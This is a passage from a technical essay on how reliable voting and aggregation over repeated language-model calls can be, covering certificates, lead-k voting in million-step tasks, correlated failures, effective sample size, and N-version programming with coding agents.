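| MATH-500, gpt-4.1-mini | 5 | 250 | 28.0% | 29.6% | 47.0% |
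| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 250 | 30.0% | 26.8% | 49.1% |

The PAC-Bayes limits are loose. If the true error rate is 2%, it would take about 4,000 labelled questions to certify an error rate of at most 4%. But ignoring the selection is worse. With an ordinary 95% upper limit on the best procedure's error rate, the error rate on the remaining questions exceeded the limit in 8% to 23% of random splits, depending on the experiment. The PAC-Bayes limit held in all 12,000 splits. Another standard method, which combines a separate running confidence limit for each procedure, gave tighter results on the larger experiments, so an engineer who only wants an upper limit should probably use that method.

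These certificates are marginal guarantees, so an overall limit of 10.9% is weak evidence about the error rate among unanimous votes. To claim that its unanimous orders are wrong at most 1% of the time, the hospital would need a pharmacist to check 299 of them and find no errors.

One procedure for Qwen on GSM8K stopped as soon as an answer led by three votes, or after nine calls. Its certified limit on the error rate was 15.4%, compared with 14.5% for a fixed vote over 17 calls. (Both limits are slightly higher than in the table because the same certificate also bounded compute use.) The procedure used about a third as many tokens as the fixed vote and had the same error rate on the other questions. A rule like this uses few enough tokens to be practical at every step of a long task.

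### Voting at every step

Suppose a task has many steps, each with one right result, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail. At each step, the system calls the model until some answer is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the probability that a call is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong calls at a step give the same answer.

The chance that the right answer wins follows from pairing up sequences of votes. Take any sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. If the original contained w wrong votes, its probability was p^(w+k) (1 − p)^w, and the mirror image has probability p^w (1 − p)^(w+k). The original is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Since this is true of every pair,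 and one side eventually wins,

P(the right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.99 and voting stops when one answer leads by k votes, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in 970,000 steps at k = 3 and about once in 96 million at k = 4. A task of 1,048,575 steps then succeeds with probability 0.34 at k = 3 and 0.99 at k = 4. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about 99, so k only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps to keep the same probability of success.

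*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) puts this into practice with a system called MAKER. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the rules, a strategy that always works, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The model therefore only had to apply the strategy correctly at each step, without planning.

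Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, which their tests on a sample of steps had shown to be the cheapest proprietary model for the job. Its error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the formula gives the whole task a 35% chance of success with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. They used k = 3, and the run finished without an error.

That is a remarkable result for a small model, though one run is limited evidence of how often the system would succeed. If we treat the steps as independent trials, a million correct steps give an upper limit of about 2.9 in a million on the error rate per step after voting. At that rate, a complete run would succeed only 5% of the time. The argument that MAKER's error rate is much lower depends on the formula, which assumes that errors don't recur when the model retries a step.

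Meyerson and colleagues tested whether errors were independent. In two separate runs over 10,000 random steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong twice. On the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected under independence, at least when the system accepted very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had made an early mistake and then reasoned in circles. MAKER therefore discards any response that exceeds 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and requests another. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which both votes were wrong.

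Step 10,241 still needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model repeatedly read one list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk on the third peg, which was actually disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of these responses then wrote disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other. Because MAKER counts only exact matches as the same answer, this split the votes for the illegal move between two candidates. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing with additional calls.

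### Steps on which the model is usually wrong

Suppose that p is 0.99 on every step except one, where it is 0.4. The right answer wins that step 23% of the time at k = 3 and 16% at k = 4. The whole task succeeds about 8% of the time at k = 3, 16% at k = 4 and 12% at k = 5. The success rate keeps falling as the required lead k increases beyond 4.

The bad step is also hard to detect in advance. It lowers the average per-step success rate by less than one part in a million, and a random sample of 10,000 steps has only about a 1% chance of including it.

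*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbe, 2026) reports steps of this kind in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of n red checkers and a row of n blue ones face each other across an empty cell, and the player must swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even n = 16 needs only 288. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed below 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, its error rate was close to zero on most steps, but from n = 12 upwards it could exceed 50% on a few. The model usually lost count in a long run of identical letters when writing out the new board, and so left out a checker.

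Their own method, also called LEAD, starts with eight calls for each step and accepts the result if all eight agree. Otherwise it prompts the model to write out the next eight steps, both from the current position and from positions one or more steps earlier. Each sequence's result for the step in question counts as a vote, and voting continues until one result leads by three. The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle.

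| Model and puzzle size | Moves | One call per step | Voting with a lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

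With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle nearly every time at sizes 14 and 16 but never at size 15. An engineer who had tested only the even sizes would have had good reason to trust it at 15. Task length predicted success poorly because success depended on whether the model encountered a board it habitually miscopied.

LEAD helps because starting from an earlier position, or continuing past the difficult step, gives the model another route to the same board, and the right result may be the most common one on that route. Meyerson and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for MAKER, rewording the prompt between votes. Neither remedy is certain to work. If a model makes the same mistake on a step 90% of the time, all eight of LEAD's opening calls will agree on it 43% of the time, and the system will accept the wrong result without further checks.

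For this puzzle there is a simpler solution. Pushkin and Abbe found that most of o4-mini's errors came from writing out the new board after choosing a correct move. A few lines of ordinary code could update the board without error, so the model would only have to choose the move.

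## How does correlation between failures change the arithmetic?

Suppose an engineer wants to predict how often a vote over eleven calls will be wrong, and all she knows about the model is its average error rate. The model is invented, and every question has two possible answers. On 90% of the questions, each call is right with probability 0.99, and on the other 10%, with probability 0.3. A single call is therefore wrong 7.9% of the time:

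0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.079

If she treats the eleven calls as independent, each wrong with probability 0.079, the majority is wrong with probability

Σ_{k=6..11} C(11,k) × 0.079^k × 0.921^(11−k) ≈ 0.00008

or about once in 12,600 questions. The true figure is 9.2%. On the easy questions a wrong majority almost never happens. On the hard ones at least six of the eleven calls are wrong 92.2% of the time, and a tenth of the questions are hard. Her prediction is too low by a factor of more than 1,000, and it also has the direction wrong, since voting makes this model slightly worse.

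### Independent on each question, correlated across questions

The true figure also relies on independence, but only between calls on the same question. On a hard question, each call is wrong with probability 0.7 whatever the other calls return, which gives the 92.2%. Real calls seem to behave similarly. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, ran votes of up to 30 calls with 13 open-weight models on five benchmarks. They estimated how often each model gives each answer to each question, then predicted the accuracy of the votes as if the calls on a question were independent. Over 650 combinations of model, benchmark and number of calls, the predictions were off by an average of 0.48 percentage points.

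The correlation appears when the engineer doesn't know whether the question is hard. Before any call, there is a 10% chance that it is. If the first call turns out to be wrong, that chance rises to 89% (0.07/0.079), and the chance that a second call is also wrong rises from 7.9% to 62%. If she had known from the start that the question was hard, the first error would not have changed her estimate of the chance that the second call is wrong, which would have stayed at 70%.

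A failure rate is a probability over random questions, so the correlation matters for any claim about the system as a whole.

### The variance of difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general rule for N-version redundancy, in which separate teams write programs to one specification and the system takes the majority output. They imagined a population of programs that teams might write and asked what share would fail on a given input x. Later writers call this share the difficulty of x. For repeated model calls, the difficulty is p(x), the chance that one call is wrong on x, and its average over inputs is p̄.

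On a fixed input, two independently produced versions both fail with probability p(x)². Averaging over inputs gives E[p(x)²], and the definition of variance turns this into

P(both fail) = p̄² + Var[p(x)]

The engineer gets the first term by multiplying the two failure rates. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In the invented example, the first term is 0.6% and the second is 4.3%, so both calls are wrong on 4.9% of questions.

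Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the rule with two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't influence each other, but their results are correlated because they share a condition.

Correlation matters even when every version is very reliable. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across real inputs, so they chose a distribution that seemed reasonable. On 98.98% of inputs, no program fails, and on each of the others, between 1% and 10% of programs fail. The average failure rate is about 0.02%. A majority of five programs then fails about 2.3 times in a million, compared with less than once in ten billion if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes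 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

### When the versions come from different methods

The variance term assumes that both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them come from different methods, A and B, such as two programming languages or two prompts. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the rule becomes

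P(both fail) = p̄_A × p̄_B + Cov[p_A(x), p_B(x)]

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When A and B are the same method, the covariance is the variance from Eckhardt and Lee's rule.

Suppose half the hospital's notes give a drug's brand name and half give its generic name. Prompt A is wrong on 2% of the brand-name notes and 8% of the generic ones, and prompt B is wrong on 8% and 2%. Either prompt alone is wrong 5% of the time. Two calls with prompt A are both wrong on 0.34% of notes. One call with each prompt gives two errors on 0.16% of notes, which is better than the 0.25% expected if the two calls failed independently.

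Negative correlation between failures is possible in theory, but evidence for it is thin. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report it in data from one experiment, which used deliberately seeded errors and which they call rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. A more realistic hope is a covariance that is positive but smaller than the variance. Even then, two versions from A can still be the better pair if B is much less reliable than A. They conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between versions because they can't assume there is none.

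Littlewood and colleagues also warn that mixing methods can make a two-out-of-three vote less reliable. Suppose three kinds of input, X, Y and Z, each make up 1% of inputs. Method A always fails on X and Y, B on Y and Z, and C on X and Z. Each method fails on 2% of inputs, and any two fail together on only 1%. But two methods fail on each of the three kinds, so the vote fails on 3% of inputs, while a vote among three versions from method A would fail on 2%.

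### How many independent votes are eleven votes worth?

The intraclass correlation, written rho, is the correlation between the outcomes of two calls on the same randomly drawn input. It equals the variance of difficulty divided by the total variance of a single outcome:

rho = Var[p(x)] / (p̄(1 − p̄))

The correlation between failures is the share of the variation that comes from which question was asked. It is 0 for model A, whose errors are random, and 1 for model B, which always fails on the same questions. In the eleven-vote example it is 0.0428/0.0728, or about 0.59.

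With rho, the engineer can work out how precisely n calls measure an average. Score each call 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances, each p̄(1 − p̄), and n(n − 1) covariances, each rho times as large. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of wrong calls:

p̄(1 − p̄) × [1 + (n − 1) rho] / n

For m independent calls the variance would be p̄(1 − p̄)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

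m = n / (1 + (n − 1) rho)

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for interviews with several members of one household, who tend to resemble each other. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/rho but never exceeds it. With rho at 0.59, eleven votes are equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes, and a million votes to about 1.7. With rho at 0.1, the limit is ten. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates that the hundredth call at that correlation adds less than 0.01 of an independent call.

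Measured values of rho are often high. Fortuna and Bertalanič found values from 0.53 to 0.97 for correctness, with a mean of 0.78. They asked the models to answer before explaining, which probably made them more repetitive. Two models reasoned first anyway and had an average rho of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the other eleven. Voting over 30 calls raised the accuracy of those two by 7.2 and 2.8 points, and changed the accuracy of the others by between −1.0 and +1.0 points.

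Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge ten times per item whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the half of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, rho was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. They also fitted a standard statistical model that treats repeated judgments as independent once the true label is fixed. Its 95% intervals for the false-accept rate, the probability of accepting a wrong answer, missed the value computed from human labels in all 42 settings. The same formula applies to panels of different models, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that one panel of nine was worth about two independent votes.

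Raising the temperature is an easy way to lower rho, but it doesn't necessarily improve the vote. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised Qwen2.5-7B's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, rho fell and the 30 calls more often included at least one right answer. The vote's accuracy stayed the same because the extra variety was spread over wrong answers.

### Why rho does not determine the error of a majority

The formula that equates eleven votes at a rho of 0.59 with 1.6 independent votes describes the variance of an average, and Bay and Yearick restrict it to that use. It does not give the error rate of a majority vote. A majority of eleven is wrong when six or more calls are wrong together. How often that happens can't be calculated from rho and the average error rate alone, because they determine only how often any two calls are wrong together.

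The three invented models below all have an error rate of 7.9% per call and a correlation between errors (rho) of 0.59. For each model, two calls are both wrong on 4.9% of questions, and eleven votes are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes.

| How the errors are spread over questions | Majority of eleven wrong | All eleven wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 70% of the time on a tenth of questions, 1% on the rest | 9.2% | 0.2% |
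| Difficulty varies smoothly, following a beta distribution | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| Always wrong on 4.8% of questions, wrong 3.2% of the time on the rest | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Voting harms the first model and helps the other two. The order reverses in the last column, so the first model would be the best of the three if a reliable checker could pick out a right answer whenever at least one of the eleven calls produced it.

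*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the shortcut as an approximation, treating the number of right votes as normally distributed with a variance that matches that of the correlated votes. This predicts a majority error of 2.4% for all three models, but the true error is two to about four times as high, depending on the model.

Rho does give a range. With two possible answers, according to Fortuna and Bertalanič, voting over an unlimited number of calls can change accuracy by at most

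2 p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − rho)

in either direction. Here that is 6 percentage points, so the error of a very large vote lies somewhere between 1.9% and 13.9%.

When failures are rare, even a small rho can make a majority vote much less reliable than it would be if failures were independent. In Eckhardt and Lee's distribution of program failures, rho is only about 0.03, and five programs are equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones. Yet a majority vote of the five fails about 27,000 times as often as it would if failures were independent. Rho is small because the variance of difficulty is tiny compared with the variance of a single outcome. But the variance of difficulty is large compared with the square of the average failure rate, which the independence calculation uses. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together.

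### A certificate for one prompt and a claim about the task

The same distinction between one question and many affects the certificates that tell an engineer when to stop voting. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) separates two claims that such a certificate might support. The realised claim is that the named answer gets more than half of the model's calls on this prompt. The population claim is that named answers get more than half of the calls on average over the whole task. If the calls on a prompt are independent, an e-process limits the risk of wrongly certifying the realised claim. It does not limit that risk for the population claim, because even when that claim is false, a suitable bet will eventually lead to a certificate on every prompt where the named answer has a true majority.

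They tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 300 problems from GSM8K and 150 from AIME, calling the model 30 times on each. The first ten calls chose the answer to name, and the other 20 counted for or against it. Rho was 0.435 on GSM8K and 0.480 on AIME, so even an unlimited number of calls on one problem would be worth only about two independent ones for the population claim. (This rho measures agreement with the named answer, not correctness.)

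On GSM8K the difference between the two claims did not matter, because nearly all the calls gave the named answer on nearly all the problems. On AIME less than half of the calls gave the named answer on average, so the population claim appears to be false. Yet the single-prompt certificate succeeded on 24% of the problems. These were all among the 49 problems on which more than half of the 20 scored calls gave the named answer, so they are no evidence against the realised claims. But it would be wrong to pool these successes and conclude that the model is consistent on AIME.

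Even on a single prompt, a certificate can also cover less than it appears to. To save money, a system may generate the beginning of an answer once and have every call continue from it. The calls are then independent only given that beginning, and the certificate covers only what the model tends to answer after it. The hospital would have the same problem if it transcribed each dictation once and sent the transcript to every call. If the transcript had "fifty" where the doctor said "fifteen", the certificate would show only that the drafts agree about the transcript. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe did not measure this kind of dependence.

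To support the population claim, they place one bet per prompt, based on the average result of that prompt's calls. The prompts are drawn independently from the task, so the usual guarantee applies again. On AIME, this version certified nothing in any resample of the prompts.

The way to strengthen a population claim is to add prompts, not calls per prompt. If the total number of calls is fixed at N, with n calls on each prompt, the variance of the overall average is proportional to

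[1 + (n − 1) rho] / N

which is smallest when n is 1. With rho at 0.48, making 3,000 calls on 100 prompts is only as informative as making one call on each of about 200 prompts.

Repeated calls become worthwhile when each new prompt has a cost of its own. If a prompt costs c_p to prepare and a call costs c_r, the best number of calls per prompt is about

√( (c_p / c_r) × (1 − rho) / rho )

The hospital's main cost for each new test order is paying a pharmacist to work out the right answer. If that costs as much as 100 calls and rho is 0.59, making about eight calls per order gives the most precise estimate of the error rate per call for a given budget.

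Some quantities can only be estimated by calling the model repeatedly on the same prompt. One is how often a call disagrees with the model's own most common answer. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, derives an upper bound on the squared error of that estimate and finds the split between prompts and calls per prompt that minimizes the bound. With a budget of 10,000 calls, the best split is about 63 prompts with 160 calls each.

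### Estimating rho, and what the estimate misses

To estimate the rho of correctness, the engineer needs labelled inputs and at least two calls on each. Suppose k of the n calls on an input are wrong. The share of pairs of calls in which both are wrong is

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The average of this over inputs estimates E[p(x)²]. Subtracting the square of the average error rate p̄ gives the variance of difficulty, and dividing that by p̄(1 − p̄) gives rho. If she made two calls on each of 1,000 questions in the eleven-vote example, she could expect about 158 wrong calls and about 49 questions with both calls wrong, which again gives a rho of 0.59.

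The uncertainty in rho depends mainly on the number of inputs. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe estimated it with a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts with replacement and recomputes rho each time. Resampling individual calls would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. The 95% interval was 0.405 to 0.544 for AIME and wider for GSM8K, 0.208 to 0.619, even though GSM8K had twice as many problems. The first ten calls all agreed on 283 of the 300 GSM8K problems, so the estimate depended heavily on the other 17.

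The inputs that most affect a majority vote's error rate are those on which a call is nearly always wrong, and a sample may contain none of them. Suppose a nurse enters a child's weight in pounds on one order in 1,000, and every draft of that order is wrong. On all other orders, a call is wrong 1% of the time. The true correlation between errors, rho, is about 0.09. But a sample of 300 labelled orders has a 74% chance of containing no such error. If it contains none, an engineer's estimate of rho will be close to zero however many calls she makes on each order. She would then calculate that a majority vote of eleven calls is wrong less than once in a billion orders, when the true rate is one in 1,000.

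More calls per input give more information about the inputs in the sample. Zhang and Martinez point out that n calls on each item determine only the first n moments of the distribution of difficulty, that is, the averages of p(x), p(x)² and so on up to p(x)^n. The error of an eleven-vote majority depends on the first eleven moments. With fewer than eleven calls per input, the engineer has to assume a shape for the distribution, such as the beta, and the three models in the table show how much the result depends on that choice.

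She can avoid the assumption by counting how often the majority is wrong on labelled orders. But she then needs 2,995 labelled orders with no wrong majority to show with 95% confidence that the vote fails on at most 1 in 1,000 orders.

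## Do different models, and the programs they write, fail on different inputs?

Repeated calls to one model tend to fail on the same questions. An engineer might try to reduce these shared failures by asking several different models, or by having each model write a program and running all the programs. Both plans follow N-version programming, the 1978 scheme that Eckhardt and Lee analysed. It runs programs written by separate teams and takes a vote on their outputs.

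The idea of using redundant programs came from hardware, where spare parts help because parts wear out at random and rarely fail at the same moment. Copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so redundancy in software can help only if programmers write separate versions with different mistakes. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the deciding question is how independent the design faults are. Cost was the other obstacle, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again.

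### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two universities wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, the Launch Interceptor Program. Each program reads a set of radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. All 27 then ran on a million random inputs, and a program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

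If program i fails at rate p_i and the programs fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is

1 − Π(1 − p_i) − Σ_i p_i Π_{j≠i}(1 − p_j)

Each program was very reliable on its own, but two or more failed together on far more inputs than this formula predicts. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should use N-version programming with care and must include dependent errors when they analyse its reliability. In a 1990 study of the faults with Susan Brilliant, they traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

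Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that critics had misdescribed their work, which tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Redundancy can help even when they aren't, because a vote can fail much more often than independence predicts and still fail less often than one program. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that multi-version systems can be worthwhile for this reason.

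### The same specification, written by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write, run and correct code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five such agents, using 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Of the 69 resulting attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Of the other 21, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed, and four gave a wrong output.

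On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently.

That ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence, because the worst program fails so often that it alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. The dependence is clearer within each language. If failures were independent, the expected number of coincident failures would be 24 among the Python programs, 5 among the Rust programs and 3 among the Pascal programs, but the observed number was 419 in each.

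The main cause was an incorrect test for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the 15 conditions depend on. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three and is too large when the triangle has an obtuse angle. For example, a circle of radius 1 contains the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), but their circumcircle has a radius of about 5, so a program with this fault would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 2. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

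Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions are hard rather than ambiguous. An ambiguity affected some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The specification allows two ways of measuring an angle, which agree in exact arithmetic but can give different results under the specification's rule for comparing rounded numbers.

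### How far one fault explains the failed votes

Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote within each of the 17,296 possible sets of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three, and 11,844 of the sets never failed.

Nearly all of the other 5,452 sets seem to have failed because of the circle mistake. The published totals fit a simple reconstruction in which 18 of the 48 programs contain it and all 18 fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote then fails on those inputs whenever at least two of its three programs come from the 18. There are 816 ways to choose all three from the 18, and 153 × 30 = 4,590 ways to choose two of them and one of the other 30 programs, which makes 5,406 sets. The remaining 46 are what we would see if one other pair of programs failed together on 10 further inputs, because any of the other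 46 programs could complete the set. The same numbers give the 429 coincident failures (419 + 10) and the average for a vote:

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99

In this reconstruction, the circle mistake accounts for 99% of the sets that failed. Without it, the average would have been about 0.03 failures per million instead of 131.

The average of 131 also describes individual systems poorly, because nearly every set fails either 419 times or never. A program chosen at random has a 38% chance of containing the circle mistake, and a random set of three has a 31% chance of making the same mistake after voting. Voting is very good at removing rare faults, including the one that made the worst program fail 10,469 times. It hardly reduces the risk from a fault that more than a third of the programs share, and it would increase the risk from one that more than half shared.

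In the 4,590 sets with two faulty programs, the third was right on those 419 inputs but was outvoted. A system that raised an alarm at any disagreement would have caught all of these cases and would have missed only the 816 sets in which all three programs were wrong. The entry tests were little help, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

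The programs did not need to come from different vendors to succeed, either. All 11 of the OpenAI Codex agent's programs that passed the entry tests were free of failures, so any three of them formed a set with no failures on these inputs. The experiment used only one specification and one program per combination of agent, model and language, and another run could easily change which agents made the mistake.

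### Less than half of the gain from independence

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered many more specifications, using 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt, five times for each combination. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, two thirds of which were edge cases such as inputs of maximum size. They counted a solution, or a vote among several, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test.

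Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. To judge these gains, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how reliable each vote would have been if its members failed independently at their own rates, and defined

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

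Effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. Voting with three programs therefore removed about 43% of the failures it would have removed if the programs had failed independently. The calculation treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard, so when programs fail together because a test is hard, it counts that as lost independence. This is the right comparison for an engineer who planned to multiply failure rates.

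The table shows how effectiveness depended on what the programs had in common.

| What varied | Same, vote of three | Mixed, vote of three | Same, vote of five | Mixed, vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model did the most to make failures fall on different inputs. All twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with further copies of themselves. Prompts that asked for unconventional solutions or for step-by-step reasoning did very little to separate the failures.

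The choice of models also mattered. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and votes among their programs reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone. With two of the weaker models, Ministral-3-14b and Qwen2.5-Coder-7b, a vote of five was less reliable than its average member.

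Programs can share a fault even when their code and test results differ. C++ programs from different models scored 0.55 on a measure of code similarity, compared with 0.76 for programs from the same model, yet programs from different models still failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs to find out why. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of passed and failed tests, but most had the same fault. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, and the programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of checking where the values were.

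### Different models answering the same question

Most systems of model calls vote on answers rather than programs. The right answer can win without a majority if the wrong answers differ from one another, so when several models fail on the same input, they do more damage if they give the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the other, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above the random rate is expected because some wrong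 options are more plausible than others, but these shared errors can still make a majority vote wrong.

On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. But models sold under different brands may still be the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time when both were wrong.

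Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. In the programming study, stronger models had less similar failures, and they avoided many simple mistakes that the weaker models shared. Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers that models gave, while the programming study compared the tests that their programs failed. Correlation may therefore rise or fall as models improve.

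When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

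Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, although a vote among the 15 models was more accurate than the models' average of about 75%. The vote was six points less accurate than the best single model, and a vote among 15 independent models with that average accuracy would have reached about 98%.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen independent random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75^15), so this is weaker evidence than it sounds for Manrique and colleagues' view that the models collectively know the answers.

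Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the questions. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Using different models does not prevent these errors. The hospital has the same problem when a nurse enters a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, because every vendor's model receives the same wrong number. The hospital would need a second source for the weight, such as a reading sent directly from the scales.

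### When errors could cancel

Averaging numerical answers might work better than voting, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this by giving 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up exactly. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1.

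The errors mostly did not cancel. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically near two million. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.83, which was still between 0.60 and 0.69 after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that common trend. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%.

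A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average team of five answers from just one of them. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. The error of a five-model mixture had a correlation of 0.98 with its members' average error, but was almost unrelated to how correlated the members' errors were.

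The other ways of creating variety had little effect. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but changed the team's error by at most about 1%. Giving each agent its own method for breaking down the problem reduced the error by 4.6%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

In another experiment, agents on the same team saw each other's answers and revised their own. After two rounds, their disagreement had fallen by 93%, but the error they shared on each question had hardly changed. For a safety system, this is arguably worse than no discussion, because disagreement is a warning sign and discussion removes most of it.

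These models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the strongest current models.

### Panels of judges

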